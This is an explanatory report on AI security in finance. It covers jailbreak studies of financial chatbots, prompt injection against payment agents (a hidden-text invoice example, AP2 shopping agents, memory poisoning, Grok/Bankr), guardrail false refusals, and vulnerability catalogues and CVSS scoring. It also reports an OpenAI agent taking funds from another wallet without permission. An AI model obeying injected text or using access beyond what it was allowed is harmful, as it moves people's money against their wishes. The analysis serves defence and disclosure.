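- α sets the balance between rewarding safe answers and penalising harmful ones, γ is the discount for a disclaimer, and λ is the penalty for disagreement. The default values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

Suppose two models each give harmful answers to eight of ten requests and refuse the other two, and the judges always agree. Both have an attack success rate of 80%. Model A gives detailed instructions without a disclaimer, so each harmful answer scores −0.5 × 1 × 1 = −0.5. Model B gives only general information and adds a disclaimer, so each harmful answer scores −0.5 × 1/3 × 0.8 = −0.13. Refusals score 0, so model A averages −0.40 and model B averages −0.11.

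Dimino and colleagues tested nine open models with 989 requests and found a real pair like this. After up to five rounds of questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 both had a success rate of 98.9%, but they scored −0.341 and −0.304, a much smaller gap than the one in the example.

The score can also hide failures. A model that answered half the requests with safe alternatives and the rest with severe, unqualified harmful answers would score 0, the same as a model that refused everything, so a bank should also look at the success rate. The disclaimer discount is debatable too, since a money launderer can ignore a warning that the advice is for educational purposes.

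Dimino and colleagues say that longer conversations made harmful answers both more frequent and more severe, but their numbers give little support for the claim about severity. Dividing a model's score by its success rate gives a rough penalty per harmful answer, which didn't grow for any of the nine models between the first round and the fifth. For Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, the penalty fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the success rate rose from 53% to 96%.

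The success rates probably overstate how often these attacks would work on a bank's chatbot. The models in the test had standing instructions to play a financial-crime expert who explains schemes without moral judgement, and a bank would instruct its chatbot to do roughly the opposite. The judges also read any reasoning the model produced before its answer, which a customer might never see. Even general information without specific steps could count as a harmful disclosure, though at low severity.

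Li's FinJailbreak (2026), as Dimino and colleagues describe it, tests prompts about market manipulation, insider trading, regulatory evasion and privacy breaches. *FinRegGuard* provides 100,000 examples of attempts to evade US financial rules, drawn from 75 regulatory documents. Each example comes with a compliant response, so developers can use them for training as well as testing, but *FinRegGuard* tested only small open models.

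### Newer models and public information

All nine models that Cheng and colleagues tested now have successors, as does the somewhat newer GPT-5.1. Hou and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request. On 275 requests about financial crimes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 89% against DeepSeek-V3.2. On 75 requests about professional ethics, the rates were 67% and 71%. GPT-5.1 may have learned to refuse obvious crimes better than misconduct that resembles ordinary work, though 75 requests is a small sample.

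Older results still matter if firms keep using older models. Dimino and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters partly because financial firms often prefer models of this size for their cost, speed and ease of control.

None of these three studies measured whether the answers would help a wrongdoer more than public information does. Measuring this would require giving one group a chatbot and another only a search engine, then comparing their plans. Hou and colleagues suggest that models help with crimes more readily than with ethical violations because court judgments and regulatory reports describe the crimes' steps in detail. If so, much of the advice is already public, though a chatbot could still save a criminal time by adapting it to a particular case.

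A criminal also has little reason to ask a bank's chatbot for help, since it may keep a record of the conversation and other models are available. But if the chatbot tells a customer that a risky bond can't lose money, the bank may have broken the rules on fair communication, even though the answer gives nobody any new knowledge.

### Manipulated chatbots and mistaken ones

These experiments tested models, not chatbots in use at banks. A bank adds its own instructions, filters and documents, which could make jailbreaks harder or create new vulnerabilities. *Financial LLM Risk Concealment*, an entry in the testing company Promptfoo's vulnerability database, lists the same nine models as Cheng and colleagues, plus any application set up to give financial advice. The entry describes what could go wrong at a bank and isn't evidence that one has been attacked.

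A real chatbot's bad answer may not be enough to show whether someone manipulated it. Two well-known cases from outside finance illustrate the difference between manipulation and error. In December 2023, a user told a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, then got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a new SUV. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had asked its chatbot an honest question about bereavement fares and been misinformed.

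A bank's chatbot might promise to refund a fee after a customer asks an ordinary question, or after a customer instructs it to confirm whatever they type. A screenshot of the promise would look the same in both cases, so the bank needs to keep the whole conversation.

### Defences and false refusals

The simplest defence is to add a safety reminder to the model's instructions. Cheng and colleagues tried four versions on GPT-4o, and the best reduced their attack's success rate only from 98.7% to 84.9%. Hou and colleagues wrote instructions specifically about financial misconduct. These cut the success rate of the rewriting attack on Chinese-language crime requests from 82% to 48% for Qwen2.5, but only from 90% to 72% for GLM-4.

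Guardrails vary just as much. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested them on several financial policies using F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail scored 0.67 on requests based on a Bank for International Settlements policy, while Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 0, meaning it caught none of the harmful ones. *ExpGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail trained on the technical language of finance, medicine and law to address this weakness.

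Stricter defences usually refuse more honest requests too. When Gehrmann et al. widened the guardrails' instructions to cover financial risks, two of the guardrails produced more false positives. Cheng et al. and Hou et al. tested defences using only harmful requests, so a model that refused every question would have scored perfectly.

As with identity checks, even a low false positive rate can block many legitimate requests when most requests are legitimate. If 100 of 100,000 requests to a bank's chatbot are for help with misconduct, a guardrail that catches 80% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 80 harmful requests and 1,998 legitimate ones. Many of the legitimate requests it blocks might come from compliance staff, who need to know how money launderers work to catch them.

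The bank can refuse fewer legitimate questions by setting different limits for different users. A public chatbot for cards and fees can decline all questions about tax structures with little loss, but an internal tool for investigators has to answer some of them. Guardrails should also check the whole conversation and the draft answer, because each question may look harmless on its own. The bank can require an employee to approve riskier text, such as an investment recommendation, before the customer sees it. That would slow replies, and the employee would need enough expertise to spot a violation that the model missed.

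## Hijacking AI agents that can move money

An AI agent with access to a payment system can be tricked into moving money before anyone notices, whereas a person may still catch a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it. The main way to hijack an agent is prompt injection, and the attacker's text can arrive in a routine document such as an invoice.

### An invoice with hidden text

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. One supplier, Northfield Timber, bills it about $18,000 a month. An attacker breaks into Northfield's email account and sends a normal-looking PDF invoice. The PDF also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace Northfield's bank details with a new account number before paying.

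The company's email system accepts the message because it comes from Northfield's real address, and nobody checks with Northfield that it sent the invoice. Software then extracts the text from the PDF, including the white text that no employee would see, and nobody compares the extracted text with the visible page. Zeng and colleagues list a similar trick that uses zero-width characters, which computers read but screens don't show.

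The model reads the invoice together with the company's instructions and follows the hidden sentence as if it were one of them, because nothing reliably separates the two. It calls the tool that edits supplier records and enters the attacker's account number. The agent shouldn't have permission to edit those records, since it doesn't need that permission to read invoices. Any change of bank details should also wait until an employee has phoned Northfield on a number already on file.

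Next, the agent requests the payment. The payment software compares the account number with the supplier record, but the agent has just changed that record, so the two match. A rule that delays payments to recently changed accounts would have helped. Finally, an employee approves the payment because the screen shows a familiar name and the usual amount, but not that the account number was changed ten minutes earlier.

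Fraudsters have long used this trick on human clerks, with a visible letter about new bank details. The usual precaution is to call a known number to confirm the change, and this works just as well for AI agents.

### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

A well-written program sends a database its command and a customer's name separately, so a name that contains a command is still just a name. A language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write the agent's context at time t as

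cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ),

where p is the user's request, d is outside data, k is fixed background knowledge and h is the history of earlier interactions. The model turns the whole context into a probability for each possible action. In the invoice example, the request to pay suppliers is in p and the hidden sentence is in d, but both affect the same calculation.

Developers can put markers around outside data and train the model not to obey instructions between them. This helps, but the markers are also text, and the model may still follow those instructions despite its training. The agent also can't ignore the invoice, because it needs the amount and due date. An attacker can exploit this by stating that Northfield's account number has changed instead of giving a command.

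### What FinVault measured

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 31 simulated workflows based on regulatory cases, such as approving loans, reviewing cross-border payments and assessing insurance claims. Each workflow has tools and a database that the agent can change. The workflows contain 107 predefined vulnerabilities, and eight attack techniques target each one, making 856 attacks. The test also includes 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms.

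An attack counts as successful only if it meets conditions that the researchers set in advance. The test software checks for these in the agent's tool calls, the database changes and the conversation. For example, if a tool returns a loan limit of 500,000 yuan and the agent approves more, the attack has succeeded, however cautious the agent's reply sounds. Most jailbreak studies provide weaker evidence because they rely on another language model to rate the answer.

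The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities that at least one attack exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.00% | 85.98% |
| GPT-4o | 37.60% | 71.03% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.05% | 57.94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.60% | 55.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.40% | 20.56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.70% | 26.17% |

The two figures in the paper's conclusion, 50.00% for the weakest model and 20.56% for the strongest, measure different things. The first is a success rate per attack, which ranged from 6.70% to 50.00%, and the second is the lowest share of vulnerabilities exploited. The share of vulnerabilities matters more if an attacker can keep trying different approaches. Sonnet did better than Haiku on that measure because its failures were concentrated in fewer vulnerabilities.

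Yang and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low rates partly to the models' tendency to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. These questions would also slow down some honest customers. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

### Plausible requests and technical tricks

Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks adapted to finance work better than technical ones. One of their financial attacks asks the agent to approve a 150,000-yuan insurance claim at once because surgery is scheduled for the next day. Honest claimants write similar messages, so the agent can't recognise the attack from its wording. A technical attack might instead encode a command as random-looking characters, which are unusual in any conversation and which many models have learned to treat as suspicious.

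The advantage is smaller than the conclusion suggests, though. Averaged over the ten models, the two financial techniques (impersonating someone in authority and applying emotional pressure) succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 22% for encoded commands and commands written in JSON, a format software uses to exchange data. Fake system notices, another technical trick, succeeded 31% of the time. Role-playing, which the paper classifies as a general jailbreak technique, had the highest success rate, at 33%.

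A believable excuse seems to matter more than financial vocabulary. In one attack, the attacker claimed to be running a system test and asked the agent to split a transfer of 1,000,000 into ten parts, which would avoid the reporting rules for large payments. Yang and colleagues say this attack worked every time.

They also report that insurance was the most vulnerable business area for most models, and suggest that insurance decisions leave more room for discretion. However, their appendix lists four workflows under insurance: supply-chain finance, wealth product valuation, debt collection and trust products. It lists insurance claims review under credit. Judging by the case counts, the results seem to use the same grouping, so they provide little evidence about insurance.

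The study also tested three guardrails.

| Guardrail | Attacks detected | Legitimate requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.10% | 29.91% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.38% | 43.93% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.07% | 12.15% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks. Yang and colleagues call LLaMA Guard 4 the most practical choice, but a bank would struggle to use it as an automatic block. If 10 of 10,000 requests were attacks, LLaMA Guard 4 would catch about six of them and stop almost 3,000 legitimate requests.

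FinVault is also limited as evidence about the invoice attack because its attacks arrive in the user's own request. It tests what happens when a customer or colleague is dishonest, not when an honest employee gives the agent a poisoned document.

### Agents that shop and pay

Studies of shopping agents more closely resemble the invoice case. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent buy things for a user through three signed records, called mandates. One describes what the user wants, another lists the contents of the cart, and the last authorises the payment. The signatures prove that nobody altered the purchase after approval, but not that the agent chose what the user wanted.

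Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, asked an AP2 agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials. In another ten, a dishonest user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice. With so few trials, the true success rate of this second attack could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

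In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran larger tests in which the user was honest and the merchant wrote the malicious text. They used AP2's unmodified sample software with Gemini Flash-Lite models, the default line for its sample agents.

| What the merchant's text did | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another user's payment methods | 90% | 50 |
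| Told the agent to alter the cart, for example by raising a price | 56% | 50 |
| Falsely claimed that the cheaper product was unavailable or discontinued | 73.3% | 90 |

The researchers reworded the instructions between rounds. Their earliest versions succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time, so the higher rates apply to a persistent attacker who can practise on the same model.

The false claim about the cheaper product contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help. The claim works like the fake headlines that misled trading agents, and a human shopper might believe it too. It succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models and 41.1% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the merchant or declined to recommend the unfamiliar product. More capable models weren't consistently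 safer, since the claim succeeded 67.1% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Louck and colleagues also tried the claim on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected it in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when it fetched the same sentence from a web page. A page without the sentence never changed the recommendation. The assistant's protection seems to cover what users type but not the web pages it reads, where a merchant's text would appear.

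Google's security document for AP2, quoted by Louck and colleagues, states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and relies on limits to contain the damage. However, the sample agent for user-confirmed purchases leaves those limits empty. Google accepted the payment-methods leak as a moderate-severity bug and was still working on a fix when the paper appeared.

### False memories

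An attack can also outlast the conversation in which it happens. Patlan and colleagues studied ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They began with a simple injection, a reply on X that asked the agent to send 0.001 ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to "my other account". The agent sent test money, then real money when the researchers repeated the request on the main network.

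The researchers stopped this attack by wrapping outside text in data markers and telling the model not to trust that text. The defence failed when the malicious text was already in the agent's memory.

In their example, Melissa sends the agent a Discord message containing false instructions about where to send transfers, followed by an ordinary question. The agent answers only the question but stores the whole message. Later, Bob asks the agent on X to send some ETH. The agent retrieves its shared history, finds Melissa's instructions, which Bob has never seen, and sends the ETH to her address.

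Memory is harder to protect because the agent relies on its history to understand new requests. Melissa's text clearly comes from a stranger when it first arrives, but once stored it looks like part of the agent's own record. Patlan and colleagues ran tests on more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and found that safety instructions weren't enough to protect against planted memories. Additional training made the attacks much less successful and preserved performance on single-step tasks. These results are from early 2025, so newer models may respond differently.

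A bank could prevent Bob's loss more simply by giving each customer a separate memory, but that wouldn't help if the poisoned text came from a document in the customer's own files. The bank could also store the source of every entry and refuse to take payment details from memory.

Attackers can also interfere with the connection between an agent and its model. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances, 2026) describes a University of California study of 428 routers, third-party services that pass requests to language models. Nine inserted malicious code into the tool commands they returned, and one took ETH from a researcher's wallet. Making the model more resistant to prompt injection wouldn't help, because the router can change the command after the model has written it.

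### Money that crypto agents have lost

Most of the public cases involve cryptocurrency agents, whose transfers are visible to everyone and usually impossible to reverse. These cases have several causes, and some aren't attacks on AI.

The clearest example of prompt injection happened in May 2026 and moved about $200,000, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. Bankr, a service that carries out trades requested in plain language, had automatically created a wallet for the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. An attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB.

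Grok only translated a message. The theft happened because Bankr treated anything Grok posted as authorization to spend money. An earlier version of Bankr had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the latest version lacked that block. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had come back.

Later that month, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) estimates the loss at $170,000 or more, but Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) says nobody had confirmed the total. The cause is still unclear. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed misplaced trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, but his post, which The Merkle reproduces, took that explanation from a reply by Bankr's own bot, which is weak evidence. One victim, Austen Allred, said there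 was no sign that anyone had logged in to his account, so the attacker may have obtained the wallets' private keys some other way.

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, probably lost money through an ordinary access failure rather than manipulation of the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* says that on 18 March 2025 an attacker reportedly entered the agent's control dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then sent 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* quotes the agent's maintainer, who said the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation".

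That seems right, because the prompts came through a channel meant for the owner's orders. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection might have followed them. *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, mentions both the unauthorised access and "malicious prompts". Someone who searched only for prompts could easily misclassify the case.

Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, lost money through its own mistake in 2026. A user on X asked it for 4 SOL (about $350 in the Solana blockchain's currency), supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. It sent 53 million of its own tokens instead. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* reports that they were worth about $250,000 at the time. The $442,000 in the headline reflects a later price peak. The recipient made only about $40,000 because selling so many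 tokens pushed the price down.

OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models used someone else's crypto wallet without permission on 26 June because it needed tokens to test a trading app (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The model had searched 362 wallet addresses for funds, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026). The tokens came from a test network and had no market value, and no outside attacker was involved. A rule that the agent could use only its own wallet would have prevented this, but filters for malicious text would not have.

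### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Several of the checks missing from the invoice example would work even if the attacker had completely fooled the model, because they restrict what the agent can do and don't depend on recognising malicious text.

Narrow permissions are the simplest of these restrictions. The furniture maker's agent could read supplier records but not edit them, and could pay only the accounts already listed. Louck and colleagues tested a list of allowed payees on the results of attacks against 27 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. The list blocked all 634 carts that would have paid the attacker. The agent must not be able to change the list, because a hijacked agent could add the attacker to it.

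The same study limited access to payment methods by having the wallet identify the user from the login session. The agent therefore can't request anyone else's cards, which prevents the leak regardless of the model's output.

Transaction limits cap the loss but miss some attacks. In Louck and colleagues' test, a spending limit equal to the requested price rejected all 534 carts with inflated prices but accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, because their totals hadn't changed. A separate rule caught those by comparing each line of the cart with what the merchant had displayed. Limits should also apply to daily or weekly totals. Otherwise, if an agent can send $5,000 at a time without approval, an attacker could steal $50,000 by requesting ten payments.

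Confirmation through a second channel means checking a payment somewhere the attacker doesn't control. The furniture maker should phone Northfield on the number it already has, since the number on the invoice could be the attacker's. If an employee confirms the payment in an app, the app should show the full account number and when it last changed, taken directly from the payment system, because the agent's summary could repeat the attacker's false claims.

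Asking users to confirm a purchase can catch deceptions that leave no other trace, but it also interrupts legitimate purchases. Louck and colleagues required confirmation whenever the agent chose a product that cost more than the cheapest one that met the request. The rule flagged all 68 successful attacks tested. It also flagged 16 of 24 legitimate requests for premium products, and none of those 16 stated a budget. The researchers didn't test how often people would read the warning before approving, which could matter more than how often it appears.

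A company can also split the agent into a part that reads and a part that acts. One model reads the invoice but has no tools, and returns only the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. A different component, which never sees the invoice's text, decides what to do with those fields. The hidden sentence might still make the first model return the attacker's account number, but ordinary software would compare it with the supplier record and stop the payment. A system called CaMeL makes a similar split, and Louck and colleagues say it reduces usefulness by several percentage points. Neither their study nor FinVault tested such a split on a financial agent, so it is uncertain how much usefulness a bank would lose.

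The evidence on recent models is strongest for the payee list and the spending limit. Both follow fixed rules, so their results should also hold up better than a model's score when attackers change their wording. But a supplier on the approved list could still bill for timber it never delivered, at the usual price and with payment to the usual account. To catch that, someone has to compare the invoice with what arrived at the warehouse.

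## How an AI vulnerability is recorded, classified and scored

Once the furniture maker discovers that its agent has paid a fraudster, it can call its bank and take away the agent's permission to edit supplier records. Warning other companies that use similar agents is harder, because the routine for warning about flaws in ordinary software works badly for AI flaws at almost every step.

### The routine for ordinary software

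Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can read customer records through a web form in an accounting program. She privately sends the vendor the steps to reproduce the problem. The vendor's security team triages the report by repeating the steps to confirm the bug and deciding how urgent it is. An organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers, often the vendor itself, reserves one for the bug. Analysts assign the bug a type from the CWE list and a CVSS severity score.

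The vendor then writes a fix, often under a deadline such as 90 days, and publishes it with the CVE record. Customers can look up the CVE number and install the update. Keeping the bug secret until publication protects customers who have no fix yet, and the deadline stops the vendor from leaving the report unaddressed. If a bug affects several vendors, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them publish together.

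### Where AI breaks the routine

Triagers assume that a bug appears whenever someone repeats the steps, but the hidden text in the invoice might work on only one attempt in 20. At that rate, a triager who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work, which would make the report look false. The triager needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. Checking a fix takes as many attempts, and even 59 failures after the change are compatible with a success rate of nearly 5%.

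It's also unclear who should receive the report. The hidden text passed through the software that reads PDFs, the model, the agent built around the model and the furniture maker's own settings, and a different organisation may be responsible for each. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, add that the cause may be bad training data or a model that a developer reused from elsewhere, and that it may be impossible to prove which.

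The same trick often works on several developers' models. AVID's *Database* lists dozens of entries from early 2026 with titles that begin "Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak". Longpre and colleagues found that recipients rarely pass reports on, so the person who discovers the flaw has to tell each developer.

A company that rents a model over the internet may not notice when the developer changes it, and a flaw found before the change may be impossible to reproduce afterwards. To investigate a flaw, the developer needs to know the model's version, its mode and how the customer accessed it. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues examined collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

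Finally, a flaw may have no patch, and keeping it secret for 90 days makes sense only if a fix is likely by then. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that firms instead collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which developers could use to harden their next models. A firm that can't reveal its model could demonstrate the same flaw on a public one, provided it has identified the cause correctly.

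They conclude that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", which seems too strong. A model's tendency to follow hidden text may be impossible to fix, but an agent's permission to edit supplier records is an ordinary design mistake. The agent's vendor could correct it, give it a vulnerability number and announce it in the usual way.

### AVID and its unsettled vocabulary

AVID has two kinds of record. A report documents one concrete failure with evidence, while a vulnerability describes a failure that recurs. AVID grades reports by their evidence:

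- An issue is a judgement based on one example or a handful.
- An advisory is a judgement based on several incidents.
- A measurement includes data and a metric.
- A detection is a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test.

AVID's *Taxonomy Library* sorts failures both by their effect on security, ethics or performance and by six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment.

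Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID* that AVID had relaunched in 2026 with 277 new reports. It now covers only general-purpose AI, such as language models and the tools and agents built on them. This matters for finance because it excludes new attacks on conventional credit, fraud and face-matching models. The older entries remain, including the one on the Shanghai tax office.

AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities until there is broad agreement on what an AI vulnerability is. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 40 vulnerabilities already in the database, all from 2022 and 2023. The term needed a clearer definition, since these entries range from the evasion of a malware detector to a security robot falling into a fountain.

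By 17 March 2026, the year's report numbers had reached 709. That total is a poor measure of how many distinct problems there were, because 75 of the reports came from running one automated scanner on one model, rnj-1-instruct.

### The other catalogues

MITRE ATLAS lists attackers' tactics, such as gaining access, and the techniques they use to achieve them. Its case studies show techniques used in sequence. Since version 5.0.0, described in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), each technique has had a maturity level. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" if an attacker has used it.

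The latest full count available, from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, is 84 techniques and 42 case studies as of November 2025. The total is probably higher now, since ATLAS publishes updates every month. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered for their contributions, which don't necessarily include reports of the banks' own failures.

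The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups public reports about the same event. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a March 2026 count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident. By the end of July, incident numbers had reached 1618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Atherton warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors were researching. For example, a group of Kosovo incidents appeared because he searched local news there. A lack of entries about banks could likewise mean that nobody has searched for incidents involving them.

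The OECD's monitor is much larger because software compiles it from news articles. The OECD's supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In September 2026 the monitor showed about 17,629 results, but this isn't a count of harms because it includes hazards as well as incidents. One of the newest results was a warning about AI by China's security minister. The data are better suited to tracking media attention, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses them to do so across 14 themes.

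CVE also covers AI software. The first 58 of AVID's 2026 reports all have CVE numbers, mostly for familiar coding errors, such as one that let outsiders reach files they shouldn't. Longpre and colleagues say that only two CVEs related to machine learning exist, but they probably mean attacks on a model's behaviour, which are much rarer in the list. CVE-2019-20634 records one such attack, in which researchers copied Proofpoint's email filter using the scores it attached to messages, then used the copy to find messages that would get through.

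Prompt injection can get a CVE number when it causes a conventional security failure in a particular product. For instance, CVE-2024-10954 covers an injection that let an attacker run code through a plugin for GPT Academic, a tool for researchers. But there is no CVE number for the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in data. CVE-AI's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* describes a similarly named but separate catalogue, which covers weaknesses in openly available models and is not part of the official CVE list.

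### One attack in three catalogues

The invoice attack would look quite different in AVID, ATLAS and AIID.

| | AVID report | ATLAS case study | AIID incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Prompt injection in an invoice-paying agent | Payment agent hijacked through a PDF | AI agent reportedly paid $18,000 to fraudster |
| Main contents | The agent and model; report type "issue"; domain "security"; stage "deployment" | Steps in order: use of a stolen email account, indirect prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools, financial harm | The date; the furniture maker as deployer; the furniture maker and Northfield Timber as harmed parties; the agent |
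| Evidence | The PDF and the agent's log | A description of each step | News articles or other public accounts |

The AVID report identifies the affected system and shows how strong the evidence is. A single theft would make it an "issue", but if a researcher repeated the attack 200 times and published the success rate, it would become a "measurement". The attack is awkward to classify because the version of AVID's categories that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce has no category for prompt injection. The nearest is probably "adversarial example". An editor could add the ATLAS technique, which Majumdar says the rebuilt database allows. The human mistakes, such as not phoning Northfield, would appear only in the free text, if at all.

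The ATLAS case study records events in order, so a security team can test its own agent at each step. It can also describe a researcher's demonstration, so an attack can be recorded before anyone loses money. But it has no standard field for the success rate or the size of the loss, which a bank would need to decide how much to spend on a defence.

The AIID entry records who was hurt and who ran the system. It could also cover a near-miss in which an employee stopped the payment, but only if someone made the event public. There is no core field for the hidden text. Editors can add a technical cause from an optional classification, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that they do so inconsistently.

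A short incident record can omit the flaw that another developer would need to fix. In Atherton's list, the title of Incident 1556, the Morse code theft from Grok's wallet, mentions the trick and the $200,000 in tokens but not that Bankr treated Grok's posts as authorisation to spend.

### The CVSS score of the invoice attack

FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the formula for CVSS. Version 4.0 relies on a lookup table, but version 3.1 is still common and easy to calculate by hand. For a flaw whose damage stays within the system that contains it,

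impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The flaw to score here is that a stranger's text can make the agent change a supplier's bank details.

| Factor | Choice for the invoice attack | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, since the invoice arrives by email | 0.85 |
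| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None on the furniture maker's system | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None, since the agent changes the record by itself | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality (C) | No loss | 0 |
| Integrity (I) | High loss | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | No loss | 0 |

The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the exploitability is 3.89. They add up to 7.48, which gives a score of 7.5, or "high".

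The formula omits the attack's success rate, so the score is 7.5 whether the attack works 5% or 50% of the time. If fraudsters sent 100 such invoices for $18,000 each and nobody noticed, the expected loss would be $90,000 at a 5% success rate and $900,000 at 50%.

The factor closest to an attack's success rate is attack complexity, which is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success. An analyst could rate an unreliable attack as "high" complexity, which lowers the score to 5.9. But the definition sets no percentage as the boundary, so attacks that succeed 5% and 50% of the time could both be rated low or both high.

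Other judgements do change the score. If the analyst decides that the attack depends on the employee who approves the payment, user interaction becomes "required" and the score falls to 6.5. CVSS also has optional adjustments for how readily available an attack method is and how much a particular company depends on the system, but neither uses a measured success rate.

### Scores designed for AI

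OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, is developing AIVSS, a vulnerability score for AI agents. A 2025 draft averages the CVSS base score with an agent score from 0 to 10, then applies a multiplier for evidence of exploitation. The agent score adds up ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and unpredictable behaviour, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1.

If the invoice agent scored 6 on these factors, the average would be (7.5 + 6) / 2 = 6.75. Accounting for the agent's special risks would therefore make the flaw look less severe than CVSS alone does. Unpredictability can change the result by at most half a point, and this factor rates the agent's behavior in general, not how often a particular attack works.

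Some developers have their own severity scales. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found four with severity ratings specific to AI. Microsoft has a table of severity by type of vulnerability, while Google assesses impact and probability separately. Google's approach comes closer to fitting the invoice case. The harm score that Dimino and colleagues proposed for financial chatbots rates a model's answers rather than the severity of a vulnerability.

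A simpler solution would be to publish the test result beside the CVSS score, for example "7.5; 3 successes in 60 attempts", with the model's version and the date. Readers could then judge the attack's severity and reliability, and repeat the test after an update. An AVID measurement can already hold this information.

### One form for several recipients

Someone reporting an AI vulnerability currently has to fill in several forms to warn everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's security form on the Bugcrowd platform) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS). Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. Longer forms help the recipient investigate but make people less likely to report.

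Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to avoid this trade-off. Its form has up to 30 fields, only six of which are required. Which other fields appear depends on the reporter's early answers about whether the flaw has caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately. The reporter can download the finished report without giving a name or leaving a copy on the server, or can choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, and the software sends each a machine-readable version.

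One submission about the invoice attack could reach the model's developer, CERT and AIID. That would save time for the person reporting it, but it wouldn't determine who has to fix the problem.

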